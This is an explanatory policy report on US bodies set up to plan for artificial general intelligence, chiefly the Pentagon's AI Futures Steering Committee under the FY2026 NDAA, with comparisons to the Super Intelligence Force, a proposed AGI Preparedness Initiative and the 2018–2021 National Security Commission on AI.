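# Government committees that plan for artificial general intelligence, and whether defence leaders should control them

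## What these committees do and what it means for defence leaders to control them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people across most mental tasks. Governments have begun to set up committees to plan for it. These committees forecast how AI will develop, track what rival countries are building, study the dangers and draft policies to deal with them. In the United States, Congress placed the AI Futures Steering Committee inside the Defense Department in December 2025. President Donald Trump put a wider AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence in October 2026. People disagree about whether the two bodies belong with the security agencies.

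AGI has no fixed meaning in US law. Kraus (2026) noted in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that Congress wrote the term into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, without defining it. An earlier version of the bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Without a definition, the committee's own members must decide when AGI has arrived, though losing that wording may matter less than it seems, since "potential" and "most" are loose words.

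Governments plan for AGI now largely because some of the people building AI say even more powerful systems are close. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in late 2026 that AI far beyond human ability is coming soon and that people might lose control of it (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By September, people in both industry and government were calling for a pause on the most advanced AI work (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

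### "Super intelligence" in official use

A change of vocabulary makes the American bodies harder to follow. In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Researchers and companies already normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the new label as an existing term of art.

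The official meaning is far broader. Giella reports that the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Software that recommends films would qualify. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that statutes keep the old term for now and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The President's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition.

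Usage has been inconsistent since. Giella found a State Department page that used "Super Intelligence" to announce an effort and then used "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old terms. So only the Super Intelligence Force's mandate, not its name, can show whether it works on AGI or on ordinary software.

### Four kinds of body

A committee's name is generally a poor guide to its powers. Federal bodies that do the same job are called "task forces", "panels", "boards" or "councils", more or less as their founders choose. It is more useful to know who sits on the body and what can happen to its findings.

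An outside advisory committee brings in people who don't work for the federal government, such as scientists, executives or state officials, to advise a department or the President. It can normally only give advice, and officials make the decisions and may ignore it. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) reports that there were 1,021 of these committees in fiscal 2023, and that Congress had required more than half of them by statute.

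An independent commission is more separate from the departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a congressional commission as a temporary body that Congress establishes to advise or to organise a commemoration, that reports to Congress, and that has at least some commissioners chosen by members of Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025. Some have had substantial resources, such as the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had 80 full-time paid staff.

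A commission cannot carry out its own recommendations, and Congress usually has no duty to reply to them. Military base closures are the notable exception. Five times between 1988 and 2005, Congress authorised a commission to draw up a list of bases to close. Once the President had approved a list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. So a commission can have real power when legislators want to limit their own power to intervene. Critics suspect that legislators more often want somebody else to take the blame for a hard decision.

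An internal steering committee consists of senior officials from a single department. The Pentagon's AGI committee is one example, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members as "top brass". They already run many of the offices that would have to act, so they do not need to persuade an outside authority before they change course. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the committee as a means for senior officials to formulate the department's own policy, which goes well beyond giving advice. However, Pentagon officials cannot give orders to other departments, such as Commerce, and they may end up judging programmes that they run.

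An interagency task force brings together officials from several departments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies use task forces and similar arrangements to develop policy, run programmes, monitor them, share information and train staff. The Super Intelligence Force is an unusually senior example. It is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Unlike a single department's committee, a task force can work across the whole government. But its chair does not normally command the other members' departments, so when they disagree with the chair, the outcome depends heavily on whether the President backs the chair.

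### Which committees must meet in public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally applies to a committee that advises the executive branch and has at least one member from outside the federal government. The committee must file a charter before it meets, announce its meetings, let the public attend, and open its minutes, drafts and working papers to inspection. An agency head can close a session on certain legal grounds but must give the reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a yearly summary of its activities. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), which contains these rules, excludes any committee made up wholly of federal officials and employees. The exclusion fits Congress's concern when it passed the law. Stuessy and Marchsteiner recount that senators feared in 1972 that advisers working out of public view could sway officials against the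 public interest, and a committee made up only of officials has no outside advisers.

The Act lets the Pentagon hold every meeting of an AGI planning committee in private, without explaining why, if all the members are officials. Adding even one scientist from an AI company would ordinarily bring the whole committee under the Act's rules, unless Congress had exempted it. Officials can still get outside knowledge without the publicity, because the Act does not cover groups that meet only to offer individual advice or exchange facts.

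### The levers of control

Control of a committee is a bundle of smaller powers, and they need not all lie in the same hands.

Chairing a committee is the most visible way to control it. The chair steers the discussion and has a large say in what counts as the committee's view. In an internal committee, the chair may also be most members' boss, which probably discourages open dissent. Choosing the members matters about as much. Agency heads choose the members of an advisory committee unless a statute or presidential directive gives the choice to someone else. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a fair balance of viewpoints on advisory committees, but not on committees of officials.

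A department can lawfully slow down even an outside advisory committee if it dislikes where the committee is heading. The committee cannot meet unless a designated federal officer calls or approves the meeting, and that officer or another must chair or attend it. The designated officer also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the President. The officer who chairs or attends can adjourn the meeting if they judge that doing so is in the public interest.

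Some of the information a planner would most want, such as what spies have learned about a rival's AI programme, is classified. Members without a security clearance have to plan without it, and even those with clearance depend on the agency that holds the files to show them the relevant ones.

A committee's reporting line is the person or body that receives its findings. Most congressional commissions report to both Congress and the President. The Congressional Research Service cautions that when a report goes to only one recipient, others may be less likely to act on it. If a committee reports only to the defense secretary, the secretary can decide whether anyone else hears about an unwelcome conclusion.

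A committee's staff and funding largely determine who writes the first draft. Congressional commissions have cost from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million, and the better-funded ones can hire their own analysts. An advisory committee normally relies on its sponsoring agency for support. When that agency is also the subject of the inquiry, its account of itself has an advantage from the start. GAO lists similar questions for any group that spans several agencies: who leads it, who takes part, how it makes decisions, and where its staff and funds come from.

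After a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the President has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for doing nothing. A secret report creates no such duty. Advisory committees lapse after two years unless the President or the responsible official renews them, so an official who controls renewal can let a committee expire. Congress can set a different lifespan for the committees it creates. In 2019 Trump ordered agencies to close at least a third of the committees that they had set up at their own discretion. A President cannot abolish a committee that a statute requires, which gives a body like the Pentagon's some protection if White House priorities change.

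### Civilian control and civilian leadership

Arguments over who should hold these powers often confuse two similar-sounding ideas. One is civilian control of the military, which means that elected and appointed civilians command the armed forces. US law builds this into the Defense Department by requiring the secretary of defense to come from civilian life. Under the statute, available on the government's publishing site, GovInfo, a former regular officer must wait seven years after active duty before taking the job, and a former general or admiral must wait ten.

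Civilian leadership of AGI planning means that a department outside the defence ministry and the intelligence agencies, such as a commerce or science department, is in charge of the planning. This is different from civilian control of the military, because a country can have complete civilian control of its military and still give the planning to its defence ministry.

A defence ministry can control a committee even when a civilian chairs it. The US deputy secretary of defense, for example, must come from civilian life, needs the Senate's consent, and cannot take office within seven years of active duty, according to the statute on GovInfo. Yet the deputy works for the defence ministry, answers to its secretary, and will naturally look at AGI first as a military problem. Senate bill S. 2604, as summarised by the legislation-tracking site Congress Docket, proposed that the deputy co-chair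 a Pentagon AGI committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a uniformed officer. Making the deputy the sole chair would remove the officer from the role but leave the committee under the defence ministry's control.

People who object to "the military" planning for AGI may be worried about officers making policy, in which case a civilian chair at the Pentagon might satisfy them. Others worry that a defence ministry will neglect jobs, science or civil liberties, and they would want a different department even if a civilian were chair. Roll Call reported that some progressives in Congress have proposed such a department, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

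An intelligence chief is hard to classify as either a defence leader or a civilian one. The director of national intelligence is not a military commander and works outside the Defense Department, so a task force under that office is not, strictly speaking, under defence leadership. But it is also hard to call that leadership civilian, because the director oversees the work of agencies that operate mostly in secret, including the Defense Department's National Security Agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act allows for this secrecy. It exempts the Central Intelligence Agency's committees outright, and it lets the director of national intelligence exempt a committee that the director's office sets up or uses, on finding that national security prevents it from complying. A commerce secretary who wanted the same privacy for outside advisers would ordinarily have to give written reasons for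 closing each meeting.

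## The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress gave the Pentagon's leaders almost full control of the AI Futures Steering Committee. Senior defence officials chair it, hold all of its named seats, control many of the classified files it would need and write its report. Congress kept some oversight by setting a deadline, requiring a copy of the findings and requiring that the unclassified part be made public.

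### From Rounds's bill to the law

The committee began as a stand-alone bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced on 31 July 2025. The bill would have required the defense secretary to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. The bill's ideas became law through the NDAA.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, traces the final wording on the committee to section 1626 of the Senate's NDAA and section 235 of the House's. ARI helped shape both sections and considers the result a win, so its praise for the committee isn't neutral, but it was well placed to know where the text came from. The House draft may have started with Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan. His proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, called for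 a Pentagon initiative to prepare the department for advanced AI and to analyse China's pursuit of it.

The NDAA became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, contains the text of the section on the committee. Much of the section follows Rounds closely, but there are significant differences.

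| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | None |
| Named members | Thirteen offices | The same thirteen |
| Duties | Five | Six, including a new policy for systems beyond any that now exist |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical |
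| Money | Resources, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad resource requirements |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Report due | 31 January 2027 | The same |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | The same |

The new name and the missing definition widen the committee's subject. Rounds had distinguished AGI from narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains", so a report on image-recognition software for drones would plainly not have served his bill's purpose. Under section 1535, members study "advanced" AI, of which AGI is the most advanced form. The term "artificial general intelligence" appears in four of the six duties, each time as something that advanced AI might approach, lead to or include. The other two duties cover "advanced or general purpose" AI. Congress did not define "general purpose" either, and people commonly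 use the phrase for chatbots already on sale.

This breadth stops committee members from putting off the work by arguing that AGI is decades away or will never come. But it also lets officials who would rather not think about AGI fill most of a report with today's software and still comply with the law. The drawback probably outweighs the advantage, because the officials have little time and today's software already gives the Pentagon plenty to decide.

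Rounds had asked for the "current trajectory" of technologies that "would support" AGI, but Congress required a "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that "could enable" it. Committee members therefore have to look further ahead, and they don't have to assume that AGI will arrive.

Rounds's bill was partly a plan for acquiring AGI. It would have directed the committee to consider new ways to pay for AGI and to look for partnerships with companies that would speed its adoption. Congress cut those passages and added technical guardrails and an assessment of whether people could override the AI. The enacted text is noticeably more cautious, though its title is less explicit about the subject.

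### Who has a seat

Uniformed officers hold seven of the thirteen named offices. They are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, and the vice chief of the National Guard Bureau. The six civilians are the deputy secretary of defense, the chief digital and AI officer, the comptroller (who handles the budget), and the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence.

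The deputy secretary and the vice chairman co-chair the committee. The defense secretary sets it up and chooses any extra members but is not a member, although ARI describes the secretary as leading it.

Officers therefore have a majority of one among the named members, but this matters less because section 1535 contains no voting rule. The deputy secretary, the civilian chair, is the department's second-ranking official and submits the report, and so would have more influence if the two chairs disagreed.

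The list leans towards people who buy and field equipment. The comptroller and the under secretary for acquisition have a large say in what the department can afford and how it buys, and the service vice chiefs help run the forces that would have to train with new systems.

Congress told the committee to formulate policy but, oddly, did not name the under secretary of defense for policy as a member. Basumallik and colleagues explain that, under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, three officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The last two both sit on the committee.

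The combatant commanders, who direct American forces in each region of the world, have no named seats either, although two of the committee's duties concern how AI affects operational commanders. The vice chairman might speak for them, but that would be hard for one officer who is also chairing the meeting.

The secretary could fill both gaps, because Section 1535 allows extra members from the military departments and any other part of the Defense Department. It does not let the secretary appoint members from the Commerce Department, the State Department or the office of the director of national intelligence. Their officials could presumably attend as guests, but they would have no right to block a conclusion or insist on adding one.

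### Could outsiders join?

The secretary may appoint representatives of "innovation centers within the defense innovation ecosystem", which, read broadly, might include people from outside government. Section 1535 defines an innovation ecosystem as a regional network of private, academic and government institutions that help develop a technology. A university laboratory or a business incubator near a military base could belong to such a network. So could one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, whose representative would be the closest the committee comes to having a member from another department.

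A narrower reading is at least as plausible. The Pentagon has its own innovation centres, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps it buy commercial technology. The next clause covers "such other organizations and elements of the Department of Defense", and the word "other" suggests that Congress considered the innovation centres part of the department too. On that reading, the definition describes the network in which the centres work, but only the centres can send someone to the committee.

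The secretary makes the choice in any case, and if an outsider joined, the Federal Advisory Committee Act could prevent the committee from working in private. Section 1535 does not exempt the committee from that Act, though the department might argue that the Act covers only committees that give advice and that this one makes policy.

The clause is therefore unlikely to change who shapes the committee's conclusions. Rounds's bill contained the same clause and the same definition, so Congress doesn't seem to have added it in response to complaints about a closed committee.

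### Six duties

Half of the committee's duties concern the department's own use of AI. The broadest of these is to write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist now, including AGI, and for reducing their risks. Rounds's bill did not include this duty.

The set of systems that the wording covers keeps changing, because companies release new frontier models many times a year and each release turns a future system into an existing one. A policy that named particular models could be out of date before the report reached Congress. The committee would do better to base its rules on what systems can do, for instance by requiring extra approval for any system that can break into a well-defended network without human help.

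Members must also analyse what would happen if the department built advanced AI into its networks. Congress asked them to cover the technology, military doctrine, training and resources, and to consider how these would affect future commanders.

Most of the safety provisions are in the committee's strategy for adopting AI. The strategy must set out guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse. It must assess whether commanders could still oversee a mission and whether people could override the AI by technical or other means. It must also estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the department would need and set measurable goals for its budget decisions.

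Congress asked for guardrails on human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The committee decides what is practical, so it can avoid the requirement where it judges guardrails impractical. A commander facing an enemy whose AI reacts within seconds may well judge this differently from a lawyer in Washington.

Forecasting is a duty of its own. Members have to analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, and Congress gave them a list to start from:

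- frontier models, and "world models" that simulate an environment so that a system can predict the results of its actions
- agentic algorithms, which let software carry out tasks by itself
- neuromorphic computing, in which engineers design chips to work somewhat like nerve cells
- cognitive science that could inform the design of AI
- new kinds of microelectronics
- the infrastructure for running AI on a very large scale

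The list is sensible, but Congress did not ask for dates or probabilities. The committee could describe every item on it without estimating when AGI might arrive. A useful forecast would also depend on what AI companies know about their unreleased models, and section 1535 gives the committee no power to make companies share that information.

The two remaining duties concern adversaries. Members must assess how rival countries' AI technology, operations and doctrine might develop, including any attempt to build AGI. They must then analyse the threats from those countries' use of AI and devise defences. Congress named no country, but Basumallik and colleagues think China is likely to be the main subject.

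Some of the dangers that people associate with AGI do not fit well under any of these duties. For example, an American company that lost control of its own model would be neither an adversary nor part of the department. The committee could consider such a case as a forecast or as a lesson for the Pentagon's own systems, but its duties do not require it to. Jobs, elections and civil liberties are even further from its mandate. Congress asked the committee to prepare one department for AGI, so a thorough report could meet every requirement without covering most of the country's preparations.

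### Meetings, the report and the end date

Section 1535 requires the committee to meet at least once every three months. If it had started on the deadline of 1 April 2026 and met immediately, it would have had to meet again by July, October and January, for a total of four meetings before the report was due. If it first met at the end of June, the minimum would be three. If it first met in November, a single meeting before the report was due could satisfy the law.

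The deputy secretary must send the findings to the congressional defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers) by 31 January 2027. Congress did not require the Pentagon to send the full version to anyone else, including the President, other departments and the committees that oversee commerce, science or intelligence.

The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. Because the committee can meet in private, this may be all the public ever sees of its work. The department could probably comply with the law by publishing a thin summary and putting everything interesting in the annex. The assessments of China will largely go there, for good reason. Hiding the rules for human override would be harder to justify, so how fully the department publishes them will be a fair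 test of how open it means to be.

Section 1535 also gives members no right to add dissenting views to the report, which the deputy secretary submits alone. If the Army's vice chief thought the forecast was far too relaxed, Congress might not find out unless it asked.

All the requirements end on 31 December 2027. The secretary could keep the committee going after that, but would not have to. Congress gave more time to two other AI bodies it created in the same act. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a team that assesses the department's AI models runs until the end of 2030, and a task force on safe environments for trying out AI runs until 1 January 2030. The committee is therefore due to end first, although it is meant to look furthest ahead. Congress may have meant it to write one good report and then be replaced, though there is no sign of a successor.

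### Is the committee likely to work?

Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, see value in the committee but are far from sure it will succeed. Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for money and senior officials' attention, and a possible future technology tends to lose out to immediate needs such as aircraft parts. A committee of the department's most senior people, with a report due to Congress, could force them to spend time on AGI.

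The Pentagon has used high-level committees before to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. It has also reorganised its AI committees when they seemed too junior. FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* describes how a four-star council replaced a three-star AI steering group. Higher rank helps when the services disagree, because the members can settle the matter in the meeting, but it doesn't give them more time.

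The committee's most obvious weakness is its lack of resources. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, in a year when the Pentagon's budget blueprint set aside $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to Axios. Its members will have to borrow staff from offices that may have none to spare. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI is an obvious place to look, but it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

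Basumallik and colleagues expect that busy members may be tempted to hand the work to subordinates. Some delegation would do no harm, since a vice chief of staff is not the best person to analyse chip designs. But subordinates would struggle with decisions that take money or authority away from someone. A colonel on loan can't promise part of the Army's budget or agree that the Navy should give up a programme. Staff in that position would have good reason to write a report that satisfies Congress and put off the hard arguments, and the committee would then exist mainly to show Congress that the Pentagon was doing something.

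The committee has eleven months between the report and its own end date, and could use them to update its policies and put them into effect across the department. Basumallik and colleagues think this work could matter more in the long run than the report itself. But Congress required only quarterly meetings in those months, so members who regard the report as the end of the committee's job could let its work lapse.

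Elsewhere in the same act, Congress required the team that assesses AI models to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each of its main milestones, starting with its creation. Section 1535 has no such rule for the Steering Committee. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a similar rule might have helped, and that until there is one, legislators will have to use letters, hearings and requests for briefings.

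### Senator Banks's questions

On 3 March 2026, four weeks before the deadline for setting up the committee, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about what it should study. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full letter.

Banks wrote that many experts expect AI to match or surpass people soon at various tasks, including AI research, but that nobody knows whether this will happen quickly or slowly. He also recalled that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had surprised much of the American national security community the year before. Given this uncertainty, he wanted the department to prepare for several possible futures, and he suggested six subjects.

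The first was China's progress. Banks asked which companies, scientists and suppliers of computing power matter most there, and how far Chinese models trail American ones. He also asked how well the Pentagon can predict a Chinese model's capabilities before its release. This is a good question for any forecaster, because the answer comes within months and anyone can check it.

Another subject was how Chinese scientists and officials think about AGI and its risks, and whether their beliefs resemble American ones. If China's leaders do not expect AGI soon, an American programme meant to build it first could prompt them to start competing.

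He then asked about what he called "rapid capability amplification", in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. He wanted to know whether this could give one country a lasting lead and how the United States would notice if China were close to it.

The other subjects were more practical. Banks proposed comparing the safety and security practices of Chinese developers with those of American companies such as OpenAI and xAI. He asked how China might sabotage or corrupt American AI development and what defences exist. He also asked whether the United States could find AI systems that China had built in secret data centres, perhaps by watching electricity use, cooling equipment and chip shipments.

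These questions are far more precise than section 1535, and answers to even half of them would be useful. But all six are about China or the contest with it, and none is about how commanders would keep control of the Pentagon's own AI. If the committee took Banks's list as its agenda, it would have only the remaining time for its duties concerning the department's own conduct.

Much of the work would fall to the intelligence agencies. Banks recognised this and suggested that the committee tell the agencies which questions matter most, so that they could collect the relevant information. The Pentagon can do some of that by itself, because the under secretary for intelligence sits on the committee and the National Security Agency is part of the department, but it cannot give orders to the Central Intelligence Agency. Answering the question about sabotage also depends on American AI companies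 being willing to discuss their weak points with the government.

Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, or by early May. A senator's letter has no legal force, but Basumallik and colleagues think that steady interest from even one or a few members of Congress could keep the committee on the department's long list of priorities. In July, they mentioned his request but no briefing.

### Has it met?

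There is no public evidence that the Steering Committee exists. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline or held a first meeting. None appears to have surfaced since, and by early December the report was due in less than two months.

The Pentagon's silence is weak evidence that the committee has not started work, because section 1535 does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone when it does. Officials could already have met privately without breaking any rule.

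Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, holds one of the committee's thirteen named seats. In May, six weeks after the deadline, he gave a House subcommittee a long account of the department's AI work. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) described the new AI strategy, software for choosing targets, a chatbot platform with 1.2 million users and plans for very large data centres, but did not mention the Steering Committee or AGI.

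Officials write such statements to promote what their offices have already done, so the omission doesn't prove that the steering committee had failed to form. But its report was due in eight and a half months, and Stanley was speaking to members of the House Armed Services Committee, which would receive it. If the steering committee had been busy, this was a natural place to mention its work. AGI planning does not seem to have been a high priority for the AI office that spring.

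The Pentagon may have set up the committee and kept it private, set it up in name only and left the work to staff, or missed the deadline. No public information yet shows which of these happened, but the committee's report should, if it comes out on time. A detailed forecast with firm recommendations would be hard to produce without debate among senior people, while a summary of existing programmes would suggest that no such debate took place.

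### Harrigan's AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026, while the committee was still out of public view, Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed a larger effort. His amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. The text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), does not mention the Steering Committee, so for a time the Pentagon could have had two bodies planning for AGI, with considerable overlap on China.

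Harrigan restored a definition of AGI, describing it as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including chemical, biological and nuclear applications, hacking, acting autonomously, persuasion, research and self-improvement. Rounds had compared AI with human intelligence in general. Harrigan's standard is higher, because it refers to experts, and easier to test. An evaluator can measure whether a model writes better attack code than a professional hacker, but would struggle to show that it had matched "human intelligence". The AI office would also have had to define several tiers of AGI, so that officials could act without waiting for a single moment when AGI arrived.

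The amendment's tasks are more concrete than the Steering Committee's. The initiative would run war games and other exercises on how AGI might cause a crisis or upset existing war plans. It would then write response plans, which would have to explain how the department would work with AI companies and the owners of large data centres in an emergency. It would look for gaps in the department's legal powers. It would also develop ways to keep dangerous systems out of rivals' hands, for which Harrigan cited the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets as a possible model.

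The most ambitious item was a study of whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself. The AI office would assess the value of a single, highly secure project led by the department, and consider its chain of command, size, location, staffing and protection against spies. The study would not commit the department to building AGI, but the office might well end up controlling the project it was assessing. A Pentagon project was not far-fetched, since Stanley had told the House a month earlier that the department was planning computing centres large enough to train the biggest models on classified data.

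Harrigan also addressed several weaknesses that Basumallik and colleagues identified in the Steering Committee a few weeks later. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. Technical staff could spend 90 days or more at a time at leading AI companies to keep their knowledge current. A separate group of analysts would follow China's progress and write a classified assessment at least once a year. The AI office would have to set measurable goals for each of its duties and explain every missed goal to Congress.

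The first report to Congress would be due within 180 days, the second 180 days after that, and then one every year. The amendment has no end date. It would let the AI office make recommendations to the President as well as to the defense secretary and Congress, and would require the office to coordinate with the Commerce and Energy departments on export controls and protecting technology.

Harrigan's text also had weaknesses. It authorised no specific sum, so the new staff might have had to compete for funds with the rest of the Pentagon, and it put the work under one official who ranks well below the deputy secretary. A specialist office would know far more about AI than a committee of vice chiefs, but it couldn't make the Navy change a budget. The two designs would have complemented each other fairly well if the office had prepared the analysis and the committee had taken the decisions,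 but Harrigan's text didn't link them.

The bill already included five of Harrigan's amendments, on subjects such as the repair of military equipment and Chinese optical fibre, when the House Armed Services Committee approved it on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*. The AGI text is dated 16 June, after that approval, so it had to be offered on the House floor. The House Rules Committee gave the bill a structured rule, which meant that members could offer only the amendments the Rules Committee had approved.

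By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Harrigan had written his section for title II, which covers research and development. Title II of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a trial of data security tools for AI systems but no AGI initiative.

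Harrigan's proposal therefore appears to have failed, although negotiators may have moved it to another title, as they did in 2025 when material from section 235 of the House bill ended up in section 1535. If they did drop it, the defence bill for fiscal 2028 is Congress's one remaining regular opportunity to replace or extend the Steering Committee before it expires. Legislators will be writing that bill during 2027 and will be able to use the committee's report if it has produced one.

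## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

Seven years before it created the Steering Committee, Congress used a defence act to set up a body with nearly the opposite design, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The NSCAI had a national security mandate, but its members were private citizens and the Pentagon did not run it. The commissioners lost a lawsuit over their secrecy. Congress enacted several of their ideas, including a Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology that looks a lot like the committee in section 1535.

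### Who chose the commissioners

Congress set up NSCAI in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. The commissioners had to consider how the United States should advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. They reported to the President and Congress, and had to publish their reports, except for any classified annex. NSCAI was an independent body within the executive branch. It was not part of the Pentagon, although Congress funded it with $10 million of the Pentagon's money, as Judge Trevor McFadden noted in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (D.D.C. 2019).

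The defense secretary chose two of the fifteen members and the commerce secretary chose one. The chair and the senior minority member of each of six congressional committees chose one member apiece. A House bill of March 2018, reproduced on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, would have let the defense secretary choose three of eleven members, so the final law roughly halved the secretary's share. A list the commission published with its final report shows who chose each member.

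| Chosen by | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| House Armed Services leaders | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft |
| Senate Armed Services leaders | Robert Work, former deputy secretary of defense; Katharina McFarland, former Pentagon acquisition official |
| House Intelligence leaders | Safra Catz, Oracle; Steve Chien, Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Senate Intelligence leaders | Chris Darby, In-Q-Tel; Jason Matheny, Georgetown University |
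| House Energy and Commerce leaders | Mignon Clyburn, former communications regulator; Andy Jassy, Amazon Web Services |
| Senate Commerce leaders | Ken Ford, Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition; José-Marie Griffiths, Dakota State University |
| Defense secretary | William Mark, SRI International; Andrew Moore, Google Cloud |
| Commerce secretary | Gilman Louie, Alsop Louie Partners |

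People responsible for defence or intelligence therefore chose ten of the fifteen commissioners. The two leaders also knew the Pentagon well. Schmidt, the chair, already headed the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department, and was a technical adviser to the board of Google's parent company, according to C4ISRNET's *House leaders appoint new members to AI commission* (2018). Work, the vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defense, the office that now co-chairs the Steering Committee. So although NSCAI did not take orders from the defense secretary, it had close ties to the defence world.

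All the commissioners kept their day jobs. They met in full about every other month and had no power to compel testimony. Their first report was due in February 2019, a month before their first full meeting, and they delivered it in July. Congress later extended the commission's life by a year, to October 2021.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

The commissioners worked in private at first. By September 2019 they had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing any notices, agendas, minutes or papers, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group.

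EPIC had asked the Pentagon for the commission's records that February. The Pentagon declined to speed up the request and did not answer EPIC's appeal. On 11 September EPIC asked the commission directly, received only an acknowledgement, and sued on 27 September.

The case depended on whether two laws applied, and the government argued that neither did. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires outside advisers to announce their meetings and open them to the public.

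Government lawyers argued that NSCAI was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act because it had no real authority of its own. McFadden disagreed in December 2019, because the Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch" and Congress had used nearly the same words when it created NSCAI. In the defence act that created NSCAI, Congress had also explicitly exempted a different commission, on cyberspace, so it could have exempted NSCAI if it had wanted to.

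The government then argued that if NSCAI was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. On 1 June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument too. NSCAI met the Freedom of Information Act's broad definition of an agency, but it could only investigate and recommend, and McFadden saw no reason why such a body could not also be an advisory committee. He ordered the commissioners to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records.

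The commissioners were technically federal employees, so as a fallback, government lawyers invoked the Federal Advisory Committee Act's exemption for committees of officials, which covers only full-time or permanent part-time staff. McFadden held that the commissioners were temporary, because their jobs would end when the commission did, and that they worked only intermittently. So if the defense secretary wanted a scientist from an AI company on the Steering Committee, hiring the scientist as a federal employee for a few months would probably not keep the meetings closed. Another judge could rule differently, since one district court's ruling does not bind the others. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the two sides settled in July 2021.

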